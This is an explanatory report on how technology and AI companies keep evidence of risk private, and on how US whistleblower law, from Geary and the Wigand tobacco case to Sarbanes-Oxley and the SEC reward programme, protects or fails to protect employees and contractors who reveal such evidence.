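# Legal and institutional protection for whistleblowers who reveal withheld evidence of risk in technology companies

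## How companies keep evidence of risk private, and what a whistleblower law has to do

A whistleblower is a person who learns of wrongdoing or danger through work and reports it to someone able to act on it, inside or outside the organisation. Whistleblower laws single out people at work because they see things that the police and ordinary citizens cannot, and because an employer can easily punish them for telling, according to *Protecting Whistle-blowers* (2025), a toolkit from the United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC) for governments drafting such laws. Retaliation is any harm that someone imposes on a person for reporting, such as dismissal, demotion, a lawsuit or loss of equity.

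Whistleblower laws forbid retaliation for certain kinds of report and give anyone who suffers it a claim against the employer. The usual justification, set out by the legal research group LawAI in *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, is that the public's interest in enforcing the law outweighs some interference with freedom of contract. That reasoning fits crimes better than it fits withheld risk evidence, which a company can often hold without breaking any law. Withheld risk evidence means test results, research or incident records that show a danger the company knows about but does not disclose.

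### Why a company might withhold evidence

Companies have several reasons not to publish evidence against their own products. Customers and officials may want the problem fixed before release, which would delay the launch. Lawyers for injured people can quote the document in court, and legislators gain a reason to regulate. Competitors can also learn something about how the company builds and tests its product from a detailed account of its failures, without having to publish anything about their own. A manager who would prefer to disclose may still conclude that the company can't risk going first.

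The tobacco industry is the standard example. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which California's governor requested, recounts how cigarette makers confirmed the harm of smoking in their own research while paying, from 1954, for public statements that stressed uncertainty. Litigation eventually forced the companies to release their internal documents. The 1998 settlement cost them an estimated $200 to $240 billion over its first 25 years, so their fear of liability was well founded, but they had delayed paying for decades. The report also describes how ExxonMobil researchers modelled global warming with 63 to 83 percent accuracy while the company publicly called such projections speculative.

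AI developers, too, know more about the risks of their models than anyone outside does. Bommasani and colleagues cite a 2024 index in which major developers scored an average of 47 percent for openness about risks and 31 percent for openness about what they did to reduce them. In June 2024, before the first US state laws on frontier AI, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies wrote in *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that the companies had only weak obligations to share such information with governments, and none to share it with civil society.

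Companies have good reasons for some of this secrecy. In its safety framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Microsoft promises to publish evaluation results, with care to limit "information hazards" (facts that would help someone do harm) and to "protect commercially sensitive information". LawAI defends both exceptions, arguing that a law protecting every disclosure about an AI model would let a company acquire a competitor's secrets by hiring one well-placed employee, and might help criminals or foreign governments reproduce a dangerous capability. But companies can also use these exceptions to withhold a result that is merely embarrassing, and an outsider who sees only that something is missing cannot tell which reason applied.

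### How companies keep staff silent

The most common tool is the non-disclosure agreement (NDA), a contract that forbids a person from revealing a company's confidential information. Employers once used NDAs mainly to guard trade secrets. According to the Upjohn Institute's *How broad non-disclosure agreements leave job seekers in the dark*, most private-sector employers in the United States now use them, increasingly to stop workers from speaking publicly about bad experiences. In a survey of nearly 2,000 people by Penn State University and the advocacy group Lift Our Voices, about 45 percent of US workers said they were bound by an NDA, according to Above the Law's *stats of the week workers legal hurdles* (2025).

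An NDA can silence a worker even when a court would not enforce it. Judges sometimes refuse to enforce such contracts against a genuine whistleblower, as LawAI notes, but the worker has to decide whether to speak before any judge has ruled. There is some evidence that NDAs keep workers quiet in practice. Sockin, Sojourner and Starr, in *Nondisclosure agreements and externalities from silence*, studied reviews on Glassdoor, a website where workers rate employers, after three states had barred companies from using NDAs to conceal unlawful conduct, and concluded that the agreements reduce the flow of negative information. Hostead, Huang and Pinto (2025), in *Employee Non Disclosure Agreements and Corporate News*, reached a similar conclusion about what employees tell journalists. Neither study concerns safety research, where the information is more technical and the legal threat probably larger.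 *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) warns that employees under confidentiality agreements might fear a breach of contract even when they talk to an outside reviewer whom the company has invited in.

A non-disparagement clause goes further than an NDA because it forbids a person to criticise a company even with public facts. A former safety researcher bound only by an NDA can still say that a company's published safety report lacks detail, but the same remark would breach a non-disparagement clause.

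Equity makes such clauses effective. Technology workers often take part of their pay in shares or options that "vest", or become theirs, over several years. If a company can cancel vested equity, or let workers keep it only if they sign an agreement, a worker who refuses to stay silent may lose more than everything else they own. OpenAI's exit agreements, which became public in 2024, are the best-known example. Equity also discourages reports when the company makes no threat, because a report that delays a release or lowers the company's value costs every colleague money. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* lists such collective rewards among the reasons staff censor themselves.

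Trade-secret law applies whether or not anyone has signed an agreement. A trade secret is information that has commercial value because it is secret and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. A test result can plausibly qualify, because it reveals both what a model can do and how its maker tests it. Someone who wrongfully discloses a trade secret can be sued or criminally charged, subject to a narrow federal immunity that dates from 2016. The law professor Sonia Katyal treats this secrecy as one of the main obstacles to outside scrutiny of algorithms in *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*. She gives the example of Christopher Wylie, who faced possible liability for breaking his NDAs when he revealed that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had harvested some 50 million Facebook profiles.

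Legal privilege protects confidential communications between a client and a lawyer from disclosure in court, and a related rule protects material that lawyers have prepared for litigation. A company that expects trouble can therefore have its lawyers commission research into risks, receive the findings and mark the memo as privileged. In 2006 a US federal judge, Gladys Kessler, found that tobacco industry lawyers had told scientists which research to undertake and had vetted their papers. The US Supreme Court stated in 1981 that the privilege covers what employees tell the company's lawyers but not the underlying facts, though this distinction is hard for a layperson to apply. The privilege also belongs to the company, so an employee cannot waive it, and a regulator's lawyers may decline to read a privileged memo that a whistleblower sends them.

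Private arbitration keeps evidence from the public later, once a dispute has begun. A worker who signs an arbitration agreement gives up the right to sue and must take any claim to a private arbitrator. The Economic Policy Institute, a research group that focuses on workers' interests, found that the share of US workers under such agreements rose from just over 2 percent in 1992 to almost a quarter by the early 2000s. Capital & Main reported that a later survey by the institute put the number at 60 million private-sector workers. Because the proceedings are confidential, the disputed test result stays private, when a lawsuit over a dismissal might have placed it in a public court file.

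The last method is to limit who sees a result, which requires no contract or lawyer. People who never saw the result cannot report it, and if only five people saw it, each knows they would be one of five suspects. For this reason, UNODC counts a person's job title, unit and login records as part of the identity that a law should keep confidential. Restricted access can also split the evidence, so that one employee knows the test result, another knows what the company told the public, and neither knows that the two conflict.

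### The seven parts of a whistleblower law

People who speak up despite all this often face retaliation. Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, drew 30 cases at random from public lists of notable whistleblowers and found retaliation in 57 to 67 percent of them. These were well-known cases, so the rate may differ for ordinary employees who complain to a manager. How much a law can do about retaliation depends on seven choices by its drafters, and a poor choice on any one can undo the rest.

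A law's *personal scope* is the set of people it protects. This matters because a company can retaliate against many people who are not its employees. Labour law often defines an employee narrowly, as someone who works for pay under another's direction. UNODC recommends also covering contractors, consultants, former staff, job applicants and colleagues who help with a report. Bommasani and colleagues point out that AI developers may need extra reporting channels and legal arrangements if the law covers contractors and other outsiders.

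*Material scope* is the set of subjects on which the law protects a report. Many statutes cover only breaches of law, which leaves out dangers that legislators haven't yet addressed. UNODC gives the example of a health worker who fails to sterilise surgical instruments, which may kill patients even if it isn't a crime. For AI, Bommasani and colleagues mention a company that releases a model in breach of its own safety policy. The main American alternative protects reports of a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety, meaning a serious and identifiable one, whether or not anyone has broken a law.

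*Reporting channels* are the people or bodies to whom a worker can make a protected report. A worker who tells the wrong recipient can lose protection for an otherwise sound report. UNODC describes three tiers (the employer, the competent authorities and the public) and advises against requiring workers to report to the employer first. Half of the whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's sample first reported inside the organisation, but over 80 percent made their last report to an outsider. A secure government office can ease the conflict with trade secrecy, because workers can give a company's information to officials without revealing it to competitors.

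The *belief standard* sets how sure a whistleblower has to be. Few workers can prove a danger on their own, and a law that protected only correct reports would deter most of them. Older statutes require "good faith", which in some countries has led to inquiries into the whistleblower's motives. Newer ones tend to require reasonable belief, meaning that the person had good grounds at the time, even if the report proves mistaken. This part of the law is harder to apply to AI than to most fields. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) notes that a "substantial and specific danger" may be difficult to prove because experts disagree widely about the risks of powerful AI and the timing of those risks is hard to foresee. It cites a proposal to protect anyone who reasonably believes that a disclosure would make a catastrophe less likely.

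The *burden of proof* decides who loses when the evidence about a dismissal is unclear. It usually is unclear, because employers seldom write down that they fired someone for reporting a hazard. The House Office of the Whistleblower Ombuds' *Best Practice Whistleblower Law Standards*, a checklist for members of the US Congress, recommends a two-step test. The worker first shows that the report was more likely than not a contributing factor in the harm. The employer's knowledge of the report and the timing of the dismissal can be enough to show this. The employer must then show by "clear and convincing evidence", a higher standard, that it would have done the same without the report. UNODC would require less of the worker, who would have to prove only that they made a protected report and that harm followed. The employer would then have to prove that the two are unconnected.

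*Remedies* are what a whistleblower receives after winning a case, such as reinstatement, lost pay and legal costs. Their timing matters as much as their size, because a worker without a salary may have to abandon a good claim long before judgment. Interim relief addresses this by restoring the job or suspending the dismissal while the case continues. Remedies are also of little use if the worker has signed away the right to them. The House Office of the Whistleblower Ombuds wants laws to state that no agreement can waive whistleblower rights, including an arbitration agreement that predates the dispute. UNODC would make NDAs void against protected reports and give the reporter immunity from lawsuits.

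*Rewards* are payments to whistleblowers, usually a share of the penalties that the authorities collect as a result of the report. They matter because many whistleblowers never recover their careers, and even a full remedy only returns people to where they started. Beri and Baker favour a reward programme for AI modelled on those of the US financial regulators, which pay 10 to 30 percent. UNODC is more cautious and would fund emergency support first. It reports that promises of large sums have raised false hopes in some countries, and have sometimes increased retaliation by making employers distrust their staff. Rewards may also be unavailable to people who reveal withheld evidence of risk, because where no law requires disclosure, there may be no penalty to share.

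### An invented case: the withheld test result

A privately held AI company in California is about to release a new model. Its tests show that the model substantially helps people without expert training towards making a biological weapon. A rival is close to releasing a comparable model. To stay ahead, the company leaves the result out of the report it publishes with the release and starts selling the model.

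The case has two variants, which pose the same danger to the public. In variant A, no rule requires the company to disclose the result, and the company has told the public nothing false. In variant B, the result contradicts a statement the company has published, for instance that its tests found no substantial help of this kind.

One person knows of the result and wants to report it. In the first version of this case, that person is an employee of the company. In the second, the person is a contracted evaluator, a specialist whom the company pays to test the model but who has never been on its staff. Either could describe the danger in a sentence, but the full test record might help someone build the weapon.

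## From dismissal at will to industry safety laws: the United States before 2002

In most of the United States, an employer can dismiss a worker at any time, for any reason or none, unless a contract or statute forbids it. Lawyers call this rule employment at will, and it also lets the worker leave at any time. In 1891, the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania applied it to a railway that had refused to take back an employee whom an investigation had cleared of wrongdoing. The court held that a company may discharge a worker "with or without cause, at pleasure". Under this rule, an employer can dismiss a worker for warning about a dangerous product. American whistleblower law consists of exceptions that courts and legislatures have added one at a time, and a worker whose case fits none of them has no protection.

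### Geary and the public-policy exception

The same court still relied on its 1891 decision in *Geary v. United States Steel Corp.* (1974). George Geary had sold steel pipe to the oil and gas industry for fourteen years. He came to believe that a new casing, designed for high pressure, had not been tested enough and was a serious danger to anyone who used it. His superiors told him to "follow directions". He agreed but kept objecting, and eventually took the matter to a vice-president. The company re-evaluated the casing and withdrew it from the market, and in July 1967 the company dismissed Geary without notice.

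That was Geary's account. The judges had to assume it was true because the trial court had dismissed his lawsuit before hearing any evidence. US Steel denied that it had withdrawn the casing because of him and offered to prove that it had sold the product for several years without incident.

Geary lost by four votes to three. He had argued that an employer should be liable for a malicious dismissal, but the majority saw no sign that US Steel wanted to hurt him or make him break the law. It thought the natural explanation for his dismissal was that he had "made a nuisance of himself" by going over his superiors' heads. He had acted in the public interest, but the majority did not think this was enough, because he was a salesman without expert qualifications, his job did not include judging whether products were safe, and almost any dismissed worker can claim to have meant well. The majority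 also feared that the threat of lawsuits would make employers hesitate to remove unsuitable staff.

Justice Roberts, dissenting, pointed out that agency law obliged Geary to pass on information his employer would want to have. The majority's ruling therefore left US Steel free to dismiss him whether he spoke up about the casing or kept quiet.

The decision nevertheless left room for later claims. The majority held only that a worker cannot sue where the employer had a plausible and legitimate reason and the dismissal violated "no clear mandate of public policy". It distinguished two cases from other states in which the mandate had been clear. In a 1959 California case, a worker had been dismissed for refusing to commit perjury, and in a 1973 Indiana case, a woman had been dismissed for claiming compensation for a work injury. Workers' right to sue over dismissals that violate a clear mandate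 became known as the public-policy exception. In *Phillips v. Babcock & Wilcox*, a Pennsylvania court traced the state's whole action for wrongful discharge to the case that Geary lost, and in *Shick v. Shirey* (1998) the state's supreme court allowed a claim much like the one from Indiana.

The exception varies from state to state. A Pennsylvania appeal court observed in 1985 that many courts refused to recognise it unless a statute protected what the worker had done. According to the majority in *Geary*, California's courts had confined it to policies that the legislature had explicitly declared. So a worker who relies on the exception usually has to identify a law that the dismissal conflicts with. That is fairly easy for someone who refused to lie under oath, but much harder for someone who reports a danger, however serious, that no legislature has considered yet.

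### Protection one industry at a time

Congress took a different approach and attached protection for workers to particular safety laws. Section 11(c) of the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 is among the oldest such provisions still in use. It forbids anyone to dismiss or discriminate against an employee for making a complaint "under or related to this Act". The worker has thirty days from the retaliation to complain to the Secretary of Labor. If the Department of Labor finds a violation, the Secretary sues the employer and can ask the court to restore the worker's job and lost pay.

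The section does not let a worker go to court without the Secretary, so a worker whose complaint the department rejects or never pursues has no other remedy under the Act. The thirty-day deadline is also a problem, because someone who has just lost a job may easily spend that long looking for a new one or for a lawyer. The Code of Federal Regulations (2005) justifies the deadline as a way to keep out stale complaints.

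The Act protects fewer complaints than its wording suggests. Under a regulation reproduced in FindLaw's *Complaints under or related to the Act*, good-faith complaints to the employer or to a state or local agency qualify. But the complaint must concern conditions at the workplace, as opposed to "general public safety and health". A factory worker is therefore protected when reporting that a machine might crush its operator, but not when reporting that the machine's output will poison customers.

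In 1978, Congress added a section protecting employees in the nuclear industry to the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974. A Senate committee report reproduced by the Department of Labor described the section as nearly identical to provisions in earlier statutes, and Congress later used the same template for other industries. The nuclear section also had a thirty-day deadline at first. Amendments in 1992 extended it to 180 days and made clear that complaints inside the company are protected, according to the Department of Labor's *Legislative History of the Energy Reorganization Act* (1992).

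The *Energy Reorganization Act* now protects an employee who tells the employer about an alleged violation of nuclear law, refuses to take part in one after pointing it out, testifies to Congress, or helps with proceedings under the Act. The burden of proof follows the two-step test that the House Office of the Whistleblower Ombuds recommends. A worker who wins can get the job back, with lost pay, damages and legal costs. Since 2005, a worker who has waited a year without a final decision from the Department of Labor can take the case to federal court.

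The Act also requires regulators to assess a reported hazard separately from any retaliation complaint. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses reactors, may not delay action on a serious hazard because a retaliation complaint about it is pending. If the Department of Labor finds that there was no retaliation, the Commission must disregard that finding when it decides whether the hazard exists.

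Congress extended protection to aviation workers in April 2000, with a law usually known as AIR21. It covers people who work for airlines, or for contractors that do safety-sensitive work for them, when they tell their employer or the federal government about a violation of aviation safety rules. They have ninety days to complain to the Department of Labor, and the law splits the burden of proof in the same way as the nuclear law. People who worked for aircraft manufacturers did not get similar protection until December 2020, after two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft had crashed.

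Each of these laws relies on one regulator's rulebook. To be protected, nuclear and aviation workers have to report what they believe are violations. They can usually identify one, because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Federal Aviation Administration have written rules for almost everything that might go wrong. Congress also had a practical reason to protect these workers, since inspectors cannot watch every reactor and hangar. The approach fails when a danger appears in an industry without a safety regulator, because there is no rule for the company to break, no agency to receive a report, and no industry-specific statute to protect its workers.

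### The danger standard for federal employees

The Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989 protects federal employees and job applicants who report what they reasonably believe to be lawbreaking, abuse of authority, gross mismanagement or serious waste of public money. It also protects those who report what they reasonably believe to be "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety", even if nobody has broken a rule. The danger standard dates from a 1978 civil service law, and drafters of AI bills have since borrowed it.

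A 1978 Senate report gave two examples to show which disclosures would be protected. The law would protect an engineer at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission who said that a reactor's cooling system was inadequate, but not an employee of the Environmental Protection Agency who complained in general terms that the agency was doing too little for the environment. Most real disclosures fall between these two, and the courts worked out how to judge them in the case of Teresa Chambers, the chief of the US Park Police.

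In November 2003, Chambers told a *Washington Post* reporter that her force had too little money and too few officers to keep the public safe in the places it patrolled. The paper published her remarks on 2 December. Three days later her superiors put her on leave, and in July 2004 they dismissed her. The Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears appeals from federal employees, treated her remarks as a disagreement about policy, so the Act would protect her only if no reasonable person could defend the policy she had criticised.

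In *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2008), the Federal Circuit, the appeal court for these cases, held that the Board had used the test for gross mismanagement by mistake. A budget decision can be lawful and defensible and still create a danger that an employee may disclose. The court told the Board to consider three factors:

- the likelihood of harm, since a danger that could cause harm only under "speculative or improbable conditions" should not qualify;
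- its timing, since harm in the near future counts for much more than harm in the distant future;
- its nature, meaning how bad the consequences would be.

The first two determine whether the danger is specific, and the third whether it is substantial.

The Board upheld the dismissal a second time, though its two members gave different reasons, and Chambers appealed again. In its second *Chambers* decision (2010), the court considered two of her statements separately. She had said that traffic accidents had increased on a parkway that often had two officers on patrol instead of the recommended four. The Act protected that statement because it identified a serious harm that had already happened, along with its cause and location. The Act did not protect her disclosure that she had asked for $8 million more for the next year, because the amount alone did not show any danger. In January 2011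 the Board ordered her reinstatement, six and a half years after her dismissal.

The court also reviewed earlier cases and found that successful whistleblowers had shown either actual harm or detailed circumstances that made harm likely to happen soon. One had coughed up blood after sandblasting at an air force site. Another, a designer of body armour, had reported that real anti-personnel mines were far more powerful than the threat he had been told to design for. His case shows that a whistleblower can succeed before anyone is hurt, provided they can explain how the injury would happen.

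The standard is therefore demanding, but many people with withheld evidence of risk could meet it if they worked for the government. The Act does not cover employees of private companies. If Geary had been a federal pipe inspector after 1989, his warning about an untested high-pressure casing would have had a good chance of protection.

### Jeffrey Wigand and the tobacco documents

Jeffrey Wigand was in the same position as Geary, with far more at stake. A biochemist, he became head of research at Brown & Williamson, the third-largest US tobacco company, in January 1989, on about $300,000 a year. He expected to develop a safer cigarette. None of the federal statutes described above protected a cigarette company's scientist who was worried about its customers' health.

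Wigand ran the laboratory but did not know about all of the company's research. The group's nicotine research took place overseas, and when he asked colleagues about code names he had heard at company dinners, they fell silent. He learned only after leaving the company that the names referred to health studies from the 1970s, according to Marie Brenner's *The Man Who Knew Too Much* (1996), a *Vanity Fair* article about his case. The company's lawyers routinely sent sensitive documents abroad, where people suing the company would find them harder to obtain.

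Wigand did see some of the editing. After scientists from the group's companies met in Vancouver to discuss health risks and a possible substitute for nicotine, the minutes were cut from about fifteen pages to three. Wigand told CBS's *60 Minutes*, in *Jeffrey Wigand Ph.D.* (1996), that a company lawyer had rewritten them to remove the discussion of a safer cigarette, because the phrase implied that existing cigarettes were unsafe. The lawyer testified that the chief executive had assigned the revision to Wigand himself. Wigand also said that Thomas Sandefur, then the company's president, had told him to stop talking about safer cigarettes, which the company denied.

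The final dispute concerned coumarin, a flavouring in the company's pipe tobacco. In 1992 Wigand read a federal toxicology report that linked it to tumours in rats and mice, and he wanted it removed at once. By Wigand's account, Sandefur replied that this would hurt sales and that the company would keep looking for a substitute. The company dismissed Wigand in March 1993, citing poor performance and communication.

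The company then sued him for discussing his severance terms with a former colleague, and cut off his severance pay and his family's health insurance. One of his daughters had spina bifida and needed expensive care. To get the insurance back, he signed a stricter, lifelong confidentiality agreement. The agreement later damaged his credibility as a witness. In a government deposition about fire safety, he followed what he said was the company's legal advice and testified that he knew of no fraud there. His opponents quoted this testimony against him after he began to say otherwise.

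In April 1994 Wigand watched Sandefur testify to Congress that he believed nicotine was not addictive. Wigand thought this was a lie and began helping the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in confidence. Frontline's *Jeffrey Wigand* recounts that, with his help, the agency had obtained thousands of pages of evidence on nicotine by the end of that summer. He also spoke to Lowell Bergman, a *60 Minutes* producer, and recorded an interview in August 1995.

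CBS did not broadcast the interview. Its general counsel, Ellen Kaden, warned that Brown & Williamson might sue for "tortious interference", which means inducing someone to break a contract with another party. Truth is a defence to libel but not to this claim, so CBS could lose even if the interview was entirely accurate. Shepard (1996), in *Fighting Back*, quoted a media lawyer who said that no such claim over a published story had ever succeeded. But CBS had weakened its position by paying Wigand $12,000 as a consultant on an earlier story and by promising to cover him if he was sued for libel. It was also about to merge with Westinghouse, and several executives involved in the decision each stood to make more than a million dollars from the merger. CBS said the merger had played no part in the decision.

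On 12 November 1995 the programme ran a tobacco story without the interview. Five days later the New York *Daily News* published Wigand's name and allegations from a leaked transcript, and Brown & Williamson sued him for fraud, theft and breach of contract.

Wigand's evidence became public through a lawsuit by the state of Mississippi, which was suing the tobacco companies to recover what it had spent on treating sick smokers and wanted his testimony. One of his lawyers warned him that he might be jailed when he returned home to Kentucky, but he testified anyway in late November. *The Wall Street Journal* published part of the testimony in January 1996, and CBS broadcast the interview on 4 February, now that its main contents were public.

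By then the company had hired investigators, who accused Wigand in a 500-page dossier of offences from shoplifting to cheating on insurance claims. The *Journal* checked the accusations and found little evidence for them. His marriage ended, and he taught high school for $30,000 a year. No whistleblower law had helped him by June 1997, when the companies reached an agreement with the states and he was freed from the industry's lawsuits.

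Wigand's contribution to the industry's defeat is hard to measure. PBS's profile, *Former Vice President, Brown & Williamson Tobacco*, calls his deposition the most important single piece of evidence to come from inside the industry. In March 1996, the month after the broadcast, the Liggett Group became the first big cigarette maker to settle with the states, and three former Philip Morris employees came forward. But a paralegal named Merrell Williams had already copied thousands of pages from a law firm that worked for Brown & Williamson. Newspapers reported on them in 1994, and the University of California put them online in July 1995, after defeating a lawsuit by the company. The documents showed that the company had known for thirty years that nicotine was addictive and that smoking caused cancer. Wigand could not have proved this from memory, but he could explain the documents and tell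 the FDA which papers to ask for. Richard Scruggs, a lawyer for Mississippi who also represented Wigand, credited both men.

### The withheld test result under these laws

The employee who knows of the withheld test result would have a better case than Geary in one respect, because testing the model requires expert judgment about product safety, and the majority in *Geary* accepted that dismissal is especially open to abuse in such jobs. But the employee would still need to show that the dismissal violated a clear public policy. In variant A, no rule requires the company to disclose the result, and a court that looked for an explicit statement from the legislature would probably find none. In variant B, the company has made a false statement, so the employee could cite laws against deceiving customers. That argument has a reasonable chance of succeeding, but the employee would find out only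 after losing the job and suing.

The federal statutes don't protect the staff in either variant. Section 11(c) would apply if the company's tests had exposed its own staff to a pathogen, but it doesn't cover the risk that customers will build a weapon, which is a matter of general public safety. The nuclear and airline laws don't apply because the company doesn't hold a nuclear licence or work for an airline. Its staff can't use the Whistleblower Protection Act because the company is private.

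If that Act did apply, the outcome would depend on how likely the harm was. The harm would be extremely severe, and it might come soon, since the model is already on sale. The employee can also name the product, the test and the result, so the report is much more specific than a general complaint that AI is dangerous. The company would reply that the danger is speculative, because nobody gets hurt unless a customer decides to make a weapon and succeeds. The body armour case suggests an answer, because that danger also depended on what an enemy would do. But soldiers in a war can expect to meet mines, while no one can say how many of the model's users want a biological weapon.

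A contracted evaluator has even less protection, because a worker who has never been an employee cannot sue for wrongful discharge, and the company can give its next contract to someone else. The nuclear law also binds a licensee's contractors, so a contractor's employees can bring a claim against the contractor, but no law of this period did the same for software.

Either of them could do what Wigand did and go to the press, at the risk of a lawsuit for breach of contract. But Wigand's evidence came out because Mississippi was already suing over people who had fallen ill and could call him as a witness. In the invented case, nobody has been harmed yet, so there is no lawsuit in which either could testify.

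## Laws against corporate fraud, rewards and trade-secret immunity, from 2002

In August 2001, Sherron Watkins, a vice-president at the energy company Enron, warned its chairman that accounting scandals might destroy the company. Within days, an outside lawyer advised Enron that Texas law did not protect corporate whistleblowers. Enron went bankrupt that December, and Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act the following summer. Unlike earlier industry-specific laws, Section 806 of the Act protects employees of publicly traded companies in any industry, but only when they report fraud.

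### What section 806 protects

The section's text appears in *Sarbanes Oxley Act (SOX)*, a page from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which handles these complaints for the Department of Labor. The section covers reports of mail fraud, wire fraud, bank fraud, securities fraud, and breaches of Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rules or of any federal law on fraud against shareholders. The SEC regulates the sale of shares and other investments in the United States.

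Section 806 does not list physical danger among its subjects, so an employee who reports that a product may kill its users is protected only if the report also concerns a deception. Wire fraud is the listed subject most likely to help such an employee, because it covers any scheme to obtain money or property by lies sent electronically, including schemes against customers. In *Sylvester v. Parexel* (2011), the Department of Labor's appeal board held that a report of wire fraud need not involve shareholders, though some courts have read the section more narrowly.

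The employee needs only a reasonable belief that the conduct is unlawful. The section protects reports to a federal agency, to a member or committee of Congress, and to a supervisor or anyone else at the company with authority to investigate. It does not protect disclosures to the press, and in *Tides v. Boeing* (2011) a federal appeal court ruled against two auditors whom Boeing had dismissed for talking to a Seattle newspaper. So a scientist in Jeffrey Wigand's position at a listed company could claim protection for telling the FDA about a fraud, but not for the interview with CBS.

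Section 806 borrows its procedure and burden of proof from the airline law of 2000. The worker must complain to the Department of Labor within 180 days, and can take the case to a federal court and jury if the department does not reach a final decision within another 180 days. A worker who wins gets the job back, lost pay with interest, and compensation for other losses, including legal costs. Since 2010 the section has also voided any agreement that waives these rights or sends the dispute to private arbitration.

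### Who can sue, and what they must prove

The Supreme Court has decided two important cases on section 806. The first, *Lawson v. FMR* (2014), concerned whom the section protects. Mutual funds usually have no employees and hire private firms to manage them. Jackie Lawson and Jonathan Zang worked for private firms that managed or advised the Fidelity funds. Both alleged retaliation after raising concerns, Lawson about the funds' expenses and Zang about a draft SEC filing. The Court held, by six votes to three, that section 806 protects the employees of a public company's private contractors as well as its own. The majority pointed out that Congress was reacting to Enron, whose outside accountants and lawyers had been well placed to see the fraud.

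Justice Sotomayor, dissenting, objected that the ruling would let a babysitter sue a parent who worked as a checkout clerk for a listed pet-shop chain. The majority did not decide the limits, and lower courts have since set some. In *Gibney v. Evolution Marketing Research* (2014), a federal court in Pennsylvania rejected a claim by an employee of a private firm who had accused the firm of overbilling a listed drug company. The court did not think Congress had meant to cover a contractor's own fraud on its listed client.

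The second case concerned proof. Trevor Murray wrote research for clients of the bank UBS and had to certify that his reports were independent. He told his supervisor that two leaders of the trading desk were pressing him to slant them. According to Justia's summary of *Murray v. UBS Securities, LLC* (2024), the supervisor told him to write what the business wanted and later recommended removing him, despite a recent strong review. UBS dismissed him about a month after his second complaint. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that a jury awarded him $903,300 and the court added $1.77 million for legal bills.

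The Second Circuit appeals court set the verdict aside and ordered a new trial because the judge had not told the jury that Murray must prove "retaliatory intent", by which the court meant something like hostility. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed that decision in February 2024. A worker must show that the report contributed to the dismissal. Evidence of hostility is one way to show this, but a company can be liable even if it bore the whistleblower no ill will. The employer can still defend itself by showing that it would have dismissed an otherwise identical employee who had not reported anything.

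Murray still lost his verdict. The trial judge had told the jury that a contributing factor is one that "tended to affect in any way" the decision. In *Murray v. UBS Sec., LLC* (2025), the Second Circuit held by two votes to one that this definition was too broad, because the report must actually help cause the dismissal. The majority gave the example of a company that asks a lawyer about the risk of a lawsuit before it dismisses a whistleblower. The report then affects how the company reaches its decision, even if it is not one of the reasons. Murray's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2025), which asked the Supreme Court to hear the case again, counted eight other appeal courts that use the broader definition. The Court declined on 24 November 2025, according to SCOTUSblog's *Murray v. UBS Securities, LLC* (2025). The standard still varies across the country, and almost fourteen years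 after his dismissal Murray faced a possible new trial.

### The SEC's reward programme

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, passed after the financial crisis, added financial rewards for whistleblowers to the existing protections. According to the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), the agency must pay people who voluntarily give it original information that leads to a successful case with sanctions of more than $1 million. Together they receive between 10 and 30 percent of the money the agency collects. The payments come from a fund financed by the companies and individuals who broke the law, so they do not reduce what victims recover.

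The SEC sets the percentage within that range. Since December 2020 it has presumed that a whistleblower should get the full 30 percent if the award would be no more than $5 million and the whistleblower has done nothing wrong. It pays less to people who took part in the misconduct or waited too long to report, and in fiscal 2025 it cut eight awards for delay. Whistleblowers do not have to report to their employer first, but doing so can increase their share. If they then go to the SEC within 120 days, it treats them as having reported on the date of their internal report, so they do not lose their place to a colleague who went to the SEC after that date but before them.

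A whistleblower can file a tip with the SEC anonymously through a lawyer, and has to reveal their identity to the agency only before it pays an award. Anonymity is more useful than a promise of confidentiality when only a few people have seen a document, though the tip's contents may still identify its source.

The SEC's whistleblower awards vary greatly from year to year. Whistleblower Network News' *SEC Annual Report Confirms Decline in Whistleblower Award Payments* gives totals of $600 million for fiscal 2023, $255 million for 2024 and $60 million for 2025. *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026* (Smoak, 2026), written for a law firm that represents whistleblowers, reports that the total rose to more than $158 million in the year to September 2026. The SEC gave awards to 65 people that year, compared with 48 the year before. The average award was about $2.4 million, less than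 half the 2024 average. A few awards make up most of the money. By August, according to Whistleblower Network News, three people had received nearly 90 percent of the $88 million awarded so far that year.

Most people who apply for an SEC whistleblower award get nothing. The SEC received about 27,000 tips in fiscal 2025, some 12,000 of them from two people, and denied awards to 275 people. It then denied all 24 claims it decided in the first quarter of fiscal 2026, according to Whistleblower Network News' *SEC Denies All Whistleblower Awards in First Quarter of 2026*. The SEC often denies claims because its staff never used the information.

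The statutory percentages have not changed under the SEC's current leadership, but enforcement has declined. The SEC (2026) announced in November that it had filed 348 enforcement actions in fiscal 2026 and obtained orders for $1.095 billion. That was 22 percent fewer actions than the year before, according to Law360's *SEC Reports Continued Decline In Enforcement Actions*. The SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, argues that such counts measure success poorly. But every whistleblower award depends on a completed case, so fewer cases now will probably mean fewer awards in a few years. Smoak finds the agency stingier with awards than it used to be, but still strongly supportive of the programme.

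### Reporting to the SEC before telling a manager

Dodd-Frank also created a second claim for retaliation, with better terms for the worker than section 806. The worker can sue in federal court without going to the Department of Labor, usually has six years to do so, and can recover twice the lost pay. Unlike section 806, it also covers private companies.

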